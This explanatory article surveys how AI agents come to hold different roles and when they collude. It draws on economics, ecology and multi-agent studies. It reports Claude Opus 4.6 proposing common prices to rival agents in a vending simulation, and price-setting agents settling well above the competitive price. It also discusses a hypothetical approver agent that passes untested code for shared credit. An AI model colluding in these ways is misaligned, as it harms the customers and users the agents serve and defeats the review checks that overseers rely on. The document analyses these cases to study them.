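# Role differentiation and collusion among AI agents

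## What roles, competition and collusion mean for AI agents

An AI agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to reach a goal. Most recent agents use a large language model, a system that is trained on text and responds to written prompts with text, to choose their actions. In a multi-agent system, several agents work on one task or trade in one market.

For example, a small software team might have one agent that writes code, one that tests it, and one that approves it or sends it back. *AgentForge* (2026) describes a similar system. Its Coder receives the description of one step and the existing file, if any. Its Tester receives the new code and the same description, and writes tests for ordinary use, unusual inputs and errors. Its Critic receives the original task and all the steps with their code, and returns a pass or fail verdict.

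An agent's role is what distinguishes its job from the other agents' jobs. Role differentiation means that agents hold different roles, whether a designer assigned those roles or the agents developed them on their own. Overlap is the extent to which two agents act on the same task, resource or customers. For example, a coding agent and a testing agent overlap only partly, because both work with the same code but only the coding agent changes it. Two coding agents told to fix the same bug would overlap almost completely.

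### The five components of a role

Two roles can differ in five ways, and a designer can change each one separately.

| Component | What it covers | How the coder and the approver might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The text that tells the agent what to do | One prompt asks for working code, the other for a verdict |
| Information | What the agent can see when it decides | Only the approver sees the full test results |
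| Tools and permissions | The actions open to the agent | Only the coder can edit files, and only the approver can release them |
| Reward | What counts as success for the agent | The coder scores for finished tasks, the approver for faults found |
| Underlying model | The language model that produces the choices | The two run on models from different developers |

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied several of these one at a time among price-setting agents: how far ahead the agent's goal reached, whether it could see its rival's past prices, and the size of its model. Permissions differ in the hospital simulation in *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), where one agent controls the resources that all the departments need and the department agents can take far fewer actions. Instructions and reward can be hard to tell apart. Keppo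 and colleagues set an agent's goal in the prompt, without retraining, and Nakamura and colleagues therefore distinguish the goal a designer specifies from the goal that the agent's behaviour fits.

In practice, many agents are assigned a role by giving them a job title in their instructions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a software team of architect, coder, tester and reviewer, with standing instructions such as "You are a senior code reviewer." *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) covers ten kinds of multi-agent application, from software development to disease simulation, and describes all ten as prompt-based. Such a title is one line of instructions, and the reviewer may still read the same files as the coder, have the same permission to change them, count the same finished task as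 success and run on the same model.

Evidence is mixed on how much assigning a role changes a model's behavior. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) reviews earlier studies, some of which found that an expert role improved a model's reasoning, while another found no reliable gain on factual questions. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) cites work in which models failed to keep an assigned persona when the prompt was reworded or when several agents debated.

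Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, compared how much an agent's persona and its underlying model affect its behavior. They simulated a social network 214 times and rotated different models through the same personas, each made up of a name, a short biography and some sample posts. With two models in the network, the model explained 10.2% of the variation in comments per post and the persona explained 8.6%. With four models, the figures were 31.7% and 5.6%. Word choice alone identified the right persona 33% of the time, 14 times the rate of chance, and the right model 92% of the time. These percentages do not transfer to a software team, because commenting on posts is very different from approving code and the personas had no assigned duties, but they are still a reason to check which model is behind each role.

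Two smaller tests suggest the same thing. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) reports that when five agents in a simulated island world were rerun without their persona file and with a shortened prompt, the range of their activities showed no clear difference after 30 hours, though five agents are too few to rule out a modest one. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), language models with personas copied from 50 human subjects still did far worse than people at a game that rewarded players for choosing differently from each other.

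Instructions that directly concern a decision can strongly affect what agents do. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) tested two prompts that both asked for long-run profit. Prices were clearly lower with the prompt that also mentioned the extra sales from undercutting a rival.

### Competition, collusion and wanted cooperation

Agents compete when one agent's gain reduces what another can get. Agents that fish from the same lake compete, because a fish caught by one is no longer available to the others. GovSim, a set of tests from 2024, includes such a lake. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reports that the best of the 15 language models tested in GovSim avoided collapse of the shared resource in only 54% of cases.

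Cooperation between agents is desirable when it serves the people or system they work for. For example, a testing agent tells a coding agent which test failed, the coding agent fixes the fault, and the user gets better software.

Collusion is coordination that benefits the agents at the expense of the people or system they should be serving. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) recounts a case that Andon Labs reported in February 2026 from Vending-Bench, the company's simulation of a vending-machine business. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common price levels to rival agents and later noted to itself that the coordination had worked.

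Definitions differ on what else collusion requires. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* includes secrecy in the usual meaning, and *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) defines collusion as a coordinated departure from rules or norms. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) requires that someone outside the group end up worse off; otherwise the agents are merely coordinating. Harm is the more workable test for AI agents because it is hard to ascribe an intention to a simple trading algorithm and, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes, existing law may not cover what such systems do.

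Tacit collusion is collusion without any exchange of messages. Two petrol stations within sight of each other may both keep a high price because each expects the other to match a cut. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a 2003 report for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues stress that tacit collusion need not be collusion in the legal sense. Economists call it collusion because the prices can look like those of a cartel.

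Agents can collude even if they aren't rivals. An agent that writes code and an agent that approves it don't compete, but if both earn credit for every finished task, the approver can pass untested code, which benefits both agents and harms the user. Less competition also doesn't mean less collusion, because collusion can be the reason competition fell. For example, two sellers might agree to keep to separate halves of a city, which economists call market division.

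### Measuring collusion against a benchmark

Agents' messages often don't show whether they are colluding or cooperating. In a classroom simulation by Nakamura and colleagues, one agent claimed a poster-making task over a private channel and suggested that its partner take a different one to avoid duplicates. This could be good teamwork or the start of collusion. To tell which, an observer has to compare the result with what would have happened without collusion.

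In a market, this non-collusive benchmark is the one-round Nash equilibrium, the set of prices at which no seller could earn more in a single round by changing its own price alone. The opposite extreme is the monopoly price, which a single owner of all the sellers would choose. Garra uses a standard test market with two sellers, a cost of 1 per unit and buyers who see the two products as slightly different. The benchmark price there is 1.473 and the monopoly price is 1.925. Since the benchmark is already well above cost, a healthy margin is not evidence of collusion.

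The three measures are price, profit and consumer surplus (what the purchases were worth to buyers beyond what they paid). Garra's demand formula connects them. For 100 potential buyers, raising the price from the benchmark to the monopoly level increases the sellers' joint profit from 44.6 to 67.5 and cuts consumer surplus from 71.5 to 32.7. Buyers lose about 39 while sellers gain about 23, and the difference of about 16 is the value of purchases that no longer take place.

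How serious a result looks depends on what it is compared with. In the same kind of market, two patient agents in the experiments of Keppo and colleagues settled at a price of about 1.80, which is 22% above the benchmark. The full monopoly price would be only 31% above the benchmark, so the agents had covered nearly three-quarters of the distance to it. A high price does not prove that an arrangement sustains it, because the agents may have failed to discover that a lower price would earn them more. Keppo and colleagues answer that the price harms consumers whatever process led to it. That is reasonable for measuring damage, but predicting whether the price would survive a new entrant or a rule change also requires understanding the process.

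A team has no market price, so Nakamura and colleagues measure the loss to the team's objective instead. They subtract the team's actual score from the score it would have reached in normal operation. If the software team would normally earn 100 points for a sound release but earns 80 when the coder and the approver cover for each other, the loss is 20. When all agents share one objective, each agent does best for itself by doing what is best for the team, apart from coordination errors. The team's normal score therefore serves as the baseline, as the one-round price does in a market.

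Honest mistakes also lower the score, so Nakamura and colleagues add a second measure. For each agent, they calculate how far it fell short of the best result it could have achieved, given what everyone else did. They then subtract the suspected group's average shortfall from the average shortfall of the other agents. A positive number means the group did better than the rest.

### The patience threshold

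A seller in a collusive arrangement can usually earn more in the current round by undercutting the others. It keeps to the arrangement only if it puts enough weight on profits in later rounds, and the minimum weight follows from simple algebra.

Let C be an agent's payoff per round while the collusion lasts, D its payoff in the round in which it breaks the arrangement, and N the non-collusive payoff in every round after that, with D larger than C and C larger than N. Let δ be the weight the agent puts on the next round, so that one unit of payoff next round is worth δ units now. Keeping to the arrangement is worth

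C + δC + δ²C + … = C / (1 − δ)

and breaking it is worth

D + δN + δ²N + … = D + δN / (1 − δ).

Keeping to it pays if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives C ≥ (1 − δ)D + δN, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N).

The right-hand side is the patience threshold. Its numerator is the one-off gain from cheating, and its denominator is the full drop in payoff from the cheating round to each round after it. The derivation assumes that the others notice a breach at once and never return to the arrangement. Keppo and colleagues prove the same condition for two sellers and show that both sellers must meet it.

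For example, in a market from *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), two sellers with no costs choose whole-number prices from 0 to 5. The cheaper seller gets all the buyers, and the sellers split them if their prices are equal. At a price of 4, each sells 30 units and earns 120. A seller that drops to 3 sells all 60 units and earns 180 in that round. If both then charge 1, each earns 30 per round. The threshold for collusion to last is therefore (180 − 120) / (180 − 30), or 0.4. In the experiment, each round had a 95% chance of being followed by another, which acts as a weight of 0.95 on the next round's earnings. This is well above the threshold, so collusion could last.

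More sellers raise the threshold. Ivaldi and colleagues take n identical sellers of one product who compete by setting prices. If they collude, they share the total profit, call it P, and each receives P/n. One that undercuts the rest by a hair takes almost all of P for a round. After that, competition drives the price down to cost and profits to zero. With C = P/n, D = P and N = 0, the threshold becomes

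(P − P/n) / P = 1 − 1/n.

To sustain a collusive price, sellers must give the next round a weight of at least 0.5 if there are two of them, about 0.67 if there are three, and 0.875 if there are eight. If that weight is the chance δ that there will be another round, the game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, so eight sellers can hold a collusive price only if they can expect to meet at least eight times.

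The payoffs can be something other than profits. For example, an approver might pass a coder's weak work in return for credit. C is then the credit the approver gets per round, D is what it would get for reporting the coder once, and N is what it earns under honest review.

The threshold marks where collusion could last, but it doesn't predict whether agents will collude. Ivaldi and colleagues say that theory does not predict which of the possible outcomes a market will reach. Applying the threshold to a language model also requires a value for δ, the agent's patience. Keppo and colleagues wrote it into the prompt as a number. Without such a number, an observer has to infer δ from the agent's behaviour.

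### Copying a function and being a copy

One agent may be able to do another's job for either of two reasons, which are easy to confuse. The first is function copying, in which an agent acquires another's ability, for example by taking over its prompt, skill file (a stored set of instructions for a task), tools or outputs. The second is that the agents are same-model copies, which are running instances of one model and may hold the same role or different ones.

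*AgentStepper* (2026) divides a software agent into the program that runs it, the language model and the tools. This division helps to distinguish agents that share a model from agents that share a function. Suppose the coder and the tester run on the same model, but the tester cannot edit files and the coder has no instructions for writing tests. They are copies of the same model with different functions. If they instead run on models from different companies, and the coder reads the tester's skill file and starts to write its own tests, the coder has copied the tester's function without sharing its model.

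Function copying threatens an agent's niche, the task or market segment in which it earns its reward, because a second agent can now work there too. Shared models raise the possibility of conformity, in which agents make the same choice because they have the same model and context. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes how an agent facing a near copy of itself might reason that the other will probably choose as it does, and so cooperate even if they meet only once. The patience threshold does not apply to a single meeting, because there is no later round in which to punish anyone. Function copying and shared models can also occur together. When two agents already run on the same model, one may need little more than some text and a few permissions to take over the other's function.

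These definitions leave the practical questions open. Why do agents divide up work, and when do they do it without anyone assigning the parts? Does giving them separate jobs reduce competition between them, and when does the division itself become collusion? Do differences in patience, information or model make collusion harder to sustain, and can a separate checker prevent it within a team? What happens to a role once another agent can easily take over its function? When copies of one model act alike, are they colluding or just making the same choice?

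## Why agents divide up work

Economists explain the division of labour by the facts that people improve with practice, their wages differ, and most are better at one job than at another. Not all of this holds for AI agents. A language-model agent doesn't tire, and unless something outside the model changes, it does a job much the same way the thousandth time as the first. Whether each explanation applies to agents depends on its mechanism.

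### Practice, switching and the price of skill

Adam Smith opened *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) with a pin workshop. Ten men who split the work into separate operations made about 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. Smith thought that an untrained man working alone could not make twenty a day. He gave three reasons for the difference: a worker who repeats one operation gets better at it, loses no time switching between jobs, and is more likely to invent a tool for it.

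Charles Babbage added cost as a reason in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832). A person who makes a whole pin must be able to do the hardest step, so the employer pays the wage for that skill even while the worker does the easy steps. Splitting the job lets the employer pay for only as much of each skill as the work needs.

The same arithmetic applies to language models with different prices. Suppose a job has 100 steps, of which 10 are hard. A large model can do any step for 10 cents, while a small one can do only the easy steps, for 1 cent each. The large model alone would cost $10. If the small model does the 90 easy steps, the job costs $1.90.

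### Comparative advantage

David Ricardo showed in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817) that two countries can both gain from specialising even when one is better at producing everything. Two agents can gain in the same way. Suppose agent A can write 10 units of code or 5 reviews in an hour, and agent B can write 4 units of code or 4 reviews. A is faster at both jobs, but it gives up 2 units of code for each review it writes, while B gives up only 1. B therefore has a comparative advantage in reviewing.

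Suppose also that every unit of code needs one review before release. Working separately, A does best by coding for 20 minutes and reviewing for 40, which gives 3.33 finished units an hour. B splits its hour evenly between coding and reviewing and finishes 2, so their combined output is 5.33 units.

If B instead only reviews, it completes 4 reviews. A codes for 36 minutes and reviews for 24, producing 6 units of code and 2 more reviews. Together they finish 6 units, 12.5% more than before, with no extra time or improvement in skill.

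Roles can also reduce output. If B does nothing but write code, the most that the pair can finish is 4.67 units, 12.5% less than with no roles. The gain from roles depends on how each agent's coding speed compares with its reviewing speed, not on how fast the agent is overall. If B could write 4 units of code or 2 reviews an hour, its ratio would be the same as A's, and no division of the work would help. The example also assumes that there is only one A, which may not be true of software that anyone can duplicate.

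### When another role costs more than it adds

Adam Smith argued that the size of the market limits how far work can be divided, because a full-time maker of pinheads needs enough customers for pins. In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1992), Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued that the difficulty of coordinating specialists often sets the limit first. Each new specialist has to receive work from others, explain its results and wait for those who are not ready. A team should therefore stop adding specialised roles when the next one would lose more output to coordination than it adds.

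In an invented example, a team with n roles produces 12√n units, so each new role adds less than the last. Coordination uses up 2 units per role, which leaves a net output of 12√n − 2n.

| Roles | Output | Coordination cost | Net output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| 4 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| 9 | 36 | 18 | 18 |
| 16 | 48 | 32 | 16 |
| 36 | 72 | 72 | 0 |

Net output peaks at nine roles. Each role uses up 2 units of output, and the ninth adds 2.06 while the tenth adds only 1.95. If each role uses up c units, the best number of roles is (6/c)². If better communication halved c from 2 to 1, the best number would rise from 9 to 36.

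### Which gains apply to AI agents

Practice is the weakest reason for language-model agents to specialise, because a model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, don't change while it works. An agent that has written a thousand tests is no better at writing them than one that has written none, unless it has saved notes or scripts.

Training a model in one role changes its weights, but the benefit may not be limited to that role. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained to work as an organisation, in which one running copy acts as chief executive and hires up to eight other copies as specialists. All the copies use the same weights, so the copy that writes code can also use whatever the model learns from testing. Practice in a role is therefore no reason to keep a particular copy in it.

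Agents, like people, can lose time when they switch between jobs. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window and measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). In Avalon-M1 the limit is 131,072 tokens. When an agent's history reaches 114,688 tokens, the software keeps up to 32,768 of the most recent and replaces everything earlier with a summary of at most 12,000. An agent that plans, codes, tests and reviews reaches that point sooner than one that only tests, and it must then look up anything it needs that the summary left out.

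Babbage argued that dividing work saves money because an employer can pay for expensive skill only where a task needs it. A team of AI agents can save money in the same way if it can choose between cheap and expensive models, but not if every agent is a copy of the same model, because a token then costs the same whatever the agent's role.

Ricardo's argument for dividing work, comparative advantage, requires agents to differ in how good they are at one job relative to another. Copies of one model with the same tools and information don't differ in this way. A designer can create a difference by giving only one agent a web browser, or by having one agent read the payment code in advance. Comparative advantage among copies is therefore often a result of assigning roles, whereas in human teams it is usually a reason for assigning them.

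Agents can also save time by working in parallel, but this doesn't require distinct roles. Three identical agents could each take a third of the files and do all the work on their share. To find out whether roles help, an experiment would have to compare teams with and without distinct roles while keeping team size, number of tokens and means of communication the same, which few experiments do.

### When learning agents specialise

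In *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025) studied whether two learning agents would divide up the work in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. The agents could each make whole soups, or one could fill the pot while the other served. Nobody assigned them roles, and they learned by trial and error from a shared reward for delivering soups.

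Mieczkowski and colleagues predicted that agents would specialise when the kitchen kept them from doing the same thing at once. With one pot, the second cook has to wait. A narrow passage has a similar effect, because two cooks get in each other's way. The prediction comes from Amdahl's law, a rule in computing which holds that the part of a job that must run one step at a time limits the gain from adding processors. For two agents, the expected speed-up from both doing the whole task is

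S = 1 / (f₁/s₁ + f₂/s₂ + …),

where f is the share of time that a subtask takes, and s is 2 if both agents can do that subtask at once and 1 if only one can. Suppose cooking in the pot takes 40% of the time and there is one pot. Then S is 1 / (0.4/1 + 0.6/2), or 1.43. A second pot raises it to 2. The lower the value, the less a second all-round cook adds, and the more reason there is to specialise.

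To measure specialisation, Mieczkowski and colleagues compared how often each agent did each kind of action. Their score is 0 if both agents did the same mix of actions and 1 if they had no action in common. In a first experiment with 3,200 kitchens, about three-quarters of the teams scored at least 0.5. As expected, teams tended to specialise less when the predicted speed-up was greater, with a moderate correlation of −0.49.

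The kitchens in that experiment also differed in size, which affected the results, so a second experiment kept the grid at five squares by five and varied the obstacles, the number of pots and the recipe over about 1,400 training runs. Of the 140 best-performing teams, one for each set-up, 81 specialised and 59 didn't. The correlation strengthened to −0.67, and a simple classifier based on the predicted speed-up sorted 91% of test cases correctly. The 91% may be unreliable, because the published scores are consistent with one error in a test set of only 11 cases. In the first experiment the classifier was right 74% of the time, about as often as always guessing "specialised" would have been.

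A third experiment gave the agents more possible situations to deal with but kept the kitchen the same size. The agents specialised more, even where two all-round cooks would in theory have been faster, probably because one narrow job is easier to learn than the whole task. Agents may therefore settle into separate roles because their training was hard, rather than because separate roles produce more soup.

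Bottlenecks partly explain why agents divide up work, and so does the way the reward combines their efforts. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Michael Amir, Matteo Bettini and Amanda Prorok, 2025) studies teams that divide their effort between several tasks. One rule turns the agents' efforts on a task into a score for that task, and a second rule combines the task scores into a reward for the team.

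An example shows why the rules matter. Two agents have an hour each and two tasks to do between them, and the team's reward is the lower of the two task scores.

- If a task's score is the larger of the two agents' efforts on it, two agents that split their time evenly score 0.5 on each task and earn 0.5. Two specialists score 1 on each and earn 1.
- If the score is the sum of the efforts, both arrangements earn 1.
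- If the score is the smaller of the two efforts, as when both must lift a table together, the even split earns 0.5 and the specialists earn nothing.

Amir and colleagues proved that the curvature of the two rules determines whether a mixed team can beat a uniform one. In general, different roles help when a task rewards concentrated effort from one agent and the team needs every task done. They then built an algorithm that adjusts a simulated environment to make differences between agents as valuable as possible, and it found the kinds of reward that the proof predicted.

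The same two roles can therefore help the software team with one job and hurt it with another. When two agents are looking for a fault, only one needs to find it, so it makes sense for them to look in different places. But if a release requires both agents to approve the same change, sending them to different places leaves it unapproved. The agents in both studies shared a reward. When agents don't share one, rivalry can also push them into different specialities.

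### A model that learns to assign roles

The agents in the cooking game could only move around and handle food. The CEO in Avalon-M1 writes a job description for each specialist, chooses its tools, and can hire or fire at any time. The agents talk on a message board and work on shared files. Zarov and colleagues trained the model in 147 environments, including software projects, financial simulations and research tasks, and gave every agent in an organisation the same credit for the joint result.

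Over training, the share of hires in the software environments whose job was building fell by 25.8 percentage points, while the share in checking roles rose by 13.5 points and the share in lead roles by 11.5. Among opening plans for building software from scratch, those that split the coding by component fell from 71% to 36%, and those that used a pipeline of building, testing and review around one main coder rose from 22% to 49%. In research tasks, hiring also shifted from researchers towards checkers.

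This is good evidence that a model can learn which roles to create, but weaker evidence that creating roles helps, because Zarov and colleagues penalised organisations that hired fewer specialists than their budget allowed. The penalty encouraged the model to hire even when one agent would have been enough. They also built the role of CEO into the design from the start.

Comparing the organisation with other ways of using the same model is more informative. Zarov and colleagues tested a single agent, a single agent made to keep working until it had used as many tokens as the organisation, and eight agents that each did the whole task separately before another copy of the model picked one answer. Selected scores, in percent, show how much the result depends on the kind of work.

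| Benchmark | One agent | One agent, more tokens | Eight separate agents | Organisation with up to eight hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JobBench (professional tasks) | 21.4 | 33.0 | 25.2 | 37.0 |
| DRACO (in-depth research) | 50.5 | 56.0 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| IMO-ProofBench (mathematical proofs) | 23.8 | 38.8 | 34.8 | 39.0 |
| BrowseComp (hard search questions) | 19.3 | 20.7 | 35.8 | 28.0 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 48.3 | 42.7 | 49.4 | 41.6 |
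| Average of all 14 benchmarks compared | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.5 | 56.3 |

The organisation scores about four points higher than the plain single agent on average, but most of that gain disappears once the single agent gets as many tokens. It scores less than a point higher than eight separate agents. The organisation does better on tasks that require dividing the work or combining the parts, as in JobBench, while separate attempts do better on search questions, where only one of the eight has to succeed and the selecting copy can recognise the success.

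The organisation mainly saves time. It reached similar scores in about a third of the time the long-working single agent took, and a little over half the time the eight separate agents took, according to a calculation that assumes fixed processing speeds.

Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of roles, because the separate agents had no roles and also couldn't talk to each other. A team of eight agents with the same job who could talk to each other would separate the two effects, but Zarov and colleagues did not include one.

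The results fit Becker and Murphy's account. Coordination took 12% of working time with one specialist and 30% with eight. On mathematical proofs, the score rose from 23.8% with a single agent to 45.2% with up to four hires, then fell to 39.0% with up to eight.

The lead role can be understood as a way of limiting the time agents spend talking to each other. If every agent talks to every other, and each link takes up a fraction c of an agent's time, then each of n agents spends c(n − 1) of its time talking. If they talk only along the lines of a hierarchy, the average is 2c(n − 1)/n, which never exceeds 2c. With nine agents and 5% per link, agents spend 40% of their time talking in the first case and 9% in the second. For the largest teams, the measured share was somewhat above what the hierarchy formula predicts and far below what the other predicts. In the software teams, specialists read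 the lead's work record 15 times as often as another colleague's. But the lead was mostly a builder, and only 6.5% of its actions were coordination.

Zarov and colleagues put two models without this training, Nemotron 3 Super and Inkling Small, into the same kind of organisation. Both scored lower than they did as single agents on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and their average scores across all 16 were 2.7 and 5.2 points lower. This may be only because they were unfamiliar with the software.

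### Specialisation without assigned roles

Agents can also divide up work when they all start with the same instructions. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The company gave 45 agents the same prompt, a virtual computer each and a shared forum. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. Over time, the 45 agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw.

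With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each directed to one part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million, so the group found about three times as many per token. But about half of the flaws the group found were outside the core folders that the independent agents had been told to search. Within those folders, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable per token. Some of the group's advantage may therefore have come from being free to look elsewhere, and the experiment doesn't show how much came from specialising.

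The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, so the much larger group missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found. Someone who wants to find as many flaws as possible has a reason to run both.

Finding flaws is easy to split up, because an agent that misses one doesn't spoil another's work, but building a game is harder to divide. Anthropic asked groups of agents to make a fantasy game in 12 hours under three prompts. One told them to form teams, one specified which teams (programming, art direction, play-testing and so on), and one appointed a CEO. The choice of prompt made little difference, and all the games were bad.

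The choice of model mattered more. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, many agents changed the same files and then abandoned the conflicting changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. This is a kind of division of labour that needs little coordination, but it leaves no agent making sure that the parts fit together. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and got most of their changes accepted.

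### Specialisation through a market

A market can sort agents into roles without a manager. In *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), all the agents run on the same unchanging model and differ only in their prompts. At each step, the agents whose conditions for acting are met enter an auction, and the highest bidder acts. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and keeps any reward its action brings.

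Suppose a planner bids 3, an executor 5 and a verifier 6, they act in that order, and the verifier's action earns a reward of 10. The planner pays 3 to the system and receives 5 from the executor, a profit of 2. The executor pays 5 and receives 6, a profit of 1. The verifier pays 6 and earns 10, a profit of 4. An agent can thus make money by leaving the task in a state that another agent will pay to work on. Agents also pay a regular rent. The system removes those that run out of money and creates altered versions of the rich ones.

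On a set of mathematics problems, Qi and colleagues raised the accuracy of such a population from 15.9% to 57.0% in the best run. The average over runs was 43.9%, below the 51.9% scored by one agent on the same model working without restrictions. The starting figure was low partly because the designers had limited the agents to short answers. The market helped these restricted agents improve, but on average they didn't do well enough to justify dividing the work.

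Results were better on financial questions, where each specialist could use only one of four tools. The population averaged 52.5%, compared with 45.0% for a single agent with all four. Removing the auction reduced the average to 48.0%. The average fell to 26.0% when the system stopped replacing failed agents with new variants, so most of the gain came from revising the agents rather than from letting them bid.

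Qi and colleagues also added an agent with access to all four tools, to see whether it would take over. It multiplied briefly and then shrank back to a single agent, while two groups of specialists grew to between five and eight agents each. The generalist's prompt filled up with broad instructions, while the specialists' prompts became more precise. This resembles the gain from a limited context, except that here the limit was room in the prompt.

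### Stable roles and useful roles

A role can become stable without making anyone more productive. In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated a village of 18 agents (two families of six, plus six others) that produced three goods over 30 rounds. The agents quickly settled into stable patterns of work. A "lock-in" score (maximum 1) rose to 0.972 when all agents started with balanced skills and to 0.985 when the groups started with different strengths.

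The score is weaker evidence of specialisation than it looks. In the simulation, an agent's skill at producing a good grows by the share of its labour that it puts into that good, so the rules build in the improvement with practice that language models lack. In one place, Ji and colleagues describe the score as comparing the proportions of an agent's labour with those of its skills. But skills are mostly the sum of past labour, so any agent that keeps to a routine will score close to 1. An agent that began with equal skills and spent a third of its time on each good in every round would score exactly 1 without specialising.

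Elsewhere, Ji and colleagues define the score by comparing an agent's skills with the goods it prefers to consume. Under that definition, a high score could even mean that the agent makes what it needs for itself, which is nearly the opposite of dividing up work. Under either definition, the score measures how closely two sets of proportions match, so it does not show whether the village produced more than it would have without specialists.

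Agents' roles can also converge. In *Advancing Collaborative Debates with Role Differentiation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Su and colleagues (2025) gave several language models random initial roles and let the roles develop together with the task. To keep the roles distinct, they added a training component that encourages the models to behave differently. They report better collaboration on seven datasets.

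Different behaviour is useful to a team only if the agents' actions complement each other. Christoph Riedl tested this in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) with a guessing game. Each agent picks a number, and the group succeeds when the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't talk, and after each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If ten agents all respond to "too high" by lowering their numbers by 5, the total drops by 50 and probably overshoots the target. The group does better if some agents change their numbers and others keep theirs the same.

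Riedl compared three versions of the prompt: a plain one, one that gave each agent its own persona, and one that added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. With the plain prompt, the agents showed little coordinated alignment. Personas gave them stable differences in behaviour. These differences became complementary only with the added instruction, when the agents' choices fitted together to serve the group's goal.

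## How separate roles change competition

The cooks in the simulated kitchen shared one reward, so neither gained by taking work from the other. Agents with separate rewards can be rivals, and giving them different jobs is an obvious way to reduce competition between them. This idea rests on two claims that need different evidence. One is that competition pushes agents into different roles, and the other is that agents compete less once they hold different roles.

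### From Darwin to competitive exclusion

Charles Darwin argued in *On the Origin of Species* (1859) that the struggle for life is usually hardest between members of the same species, because they live in the same places, eat the same food and face the same dangers. Offspring that differ from their relatives escape some of that struggle. He gave the example of a meat-eating animal that had become as numerous as its country could support. Its descendants could multiply further only by varying, such as by hunting new prey, climbing trees or living in water. Darwin called this divergence of character. He also noted that other animals already hunted that prey or lived in those places, so the descendants competed less with each other but more with those animals.

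The sociologist Émile Durkheim applied the argument to occupations in *The Division of Labour in Society* (1893). People crowded into a city can live side by side if they want different things. A soldier seeks glory and a businessman seeks wealth, so neither has to defeat the other. An eye doctor doesn't compete with a psychiatrist, but a brewer does compete with a wine-grower, because their products meet a similar need. Durkheim also described what he called an anomic division of labour, in which specialists have no settled rules for dealing with each other and conflict continues. One of his examples was the conflict between employers and workers, even though their jobs are very different.

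In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), the biologist Georgy Gause described experiments on competition between species of single-celled animals. *Paramecium aurelia* and *Paramecium caudatum* each did well alone on a diet of bacteria, but when they shared a tube, *aurelia* displaced *caudatum*. In later experiments, *caudatum* survived alongside *Paramecium bursaria* because the two fed mainly in different parts of the tube.

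In *The Competitive Exclusion Principle* (1960), the ecologist Garrett Hardin summarised the principle as "complete competitors cannot coexist." He argued from arithmetic that if two populations depend on the same limited resource and one multiplies slightly faster, it eventually displaces the other. If they start out equal, a 1% advantage per generation leaves one outnumbering the other by about 21,000 to one after a thousand generations. Hardin warned that observation cannot refute the principle, because an ecologist can always suppose that two coexisting species differ in some unnoticed way.

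The arithmetic applies to AI agents only if something removes the less successful ones. The auction that Qi and colleagues built removed agents that ran out of money. But in an ordinary software team, two coding agents can keep doing the same job indefinitely, and if they are copies of one model, neither has a lasting advantage for selection to act on.

### How agents spread over niches

A simple model shows how much separate roles can reduce competition when no agents leave. In 1973 the economist Robert Rosenthal introduced congestion games, in which a player's payoff depends on how many others choose the same resource. Suppose a niche is worth V per round and the k agents in it share that value equally, so each gets V/k. A new agent that joins them gets V/(k + 1).

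Take four agents and two niches, each worth 12.

| Agents in each niche | Payoff per agent | Payoff after moving from the fuller niche | Does the move pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 3 | 12 | Yes |
| 3 and 1 | 4 and 12 | 6 | Yes |
| 2 and 2 | 6 and 6 | 4 | No |

The agents settle with two in each niche. An agent that switched would be one of three in its new niche and earn 4 instead of 6.

Rosenthal proved that games of this kind always have a stable arrangement. The proof uses a sum, found by calculating V/1 + V/2 + … + V/k for each niche and adding the results. When one agent moves, this sum changes by exactly as much as that agent's own payoff. In the example, it rises by 9, from 25 to 34, when the first agent leaves the crowded niche, and by 2, from 34 to 36, when the next one leaves. Every profitable move raises the sum, and there are only finitely many ways to arrange the agents,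 so they must eventually reach an arrangement where none of them can gain by moving.

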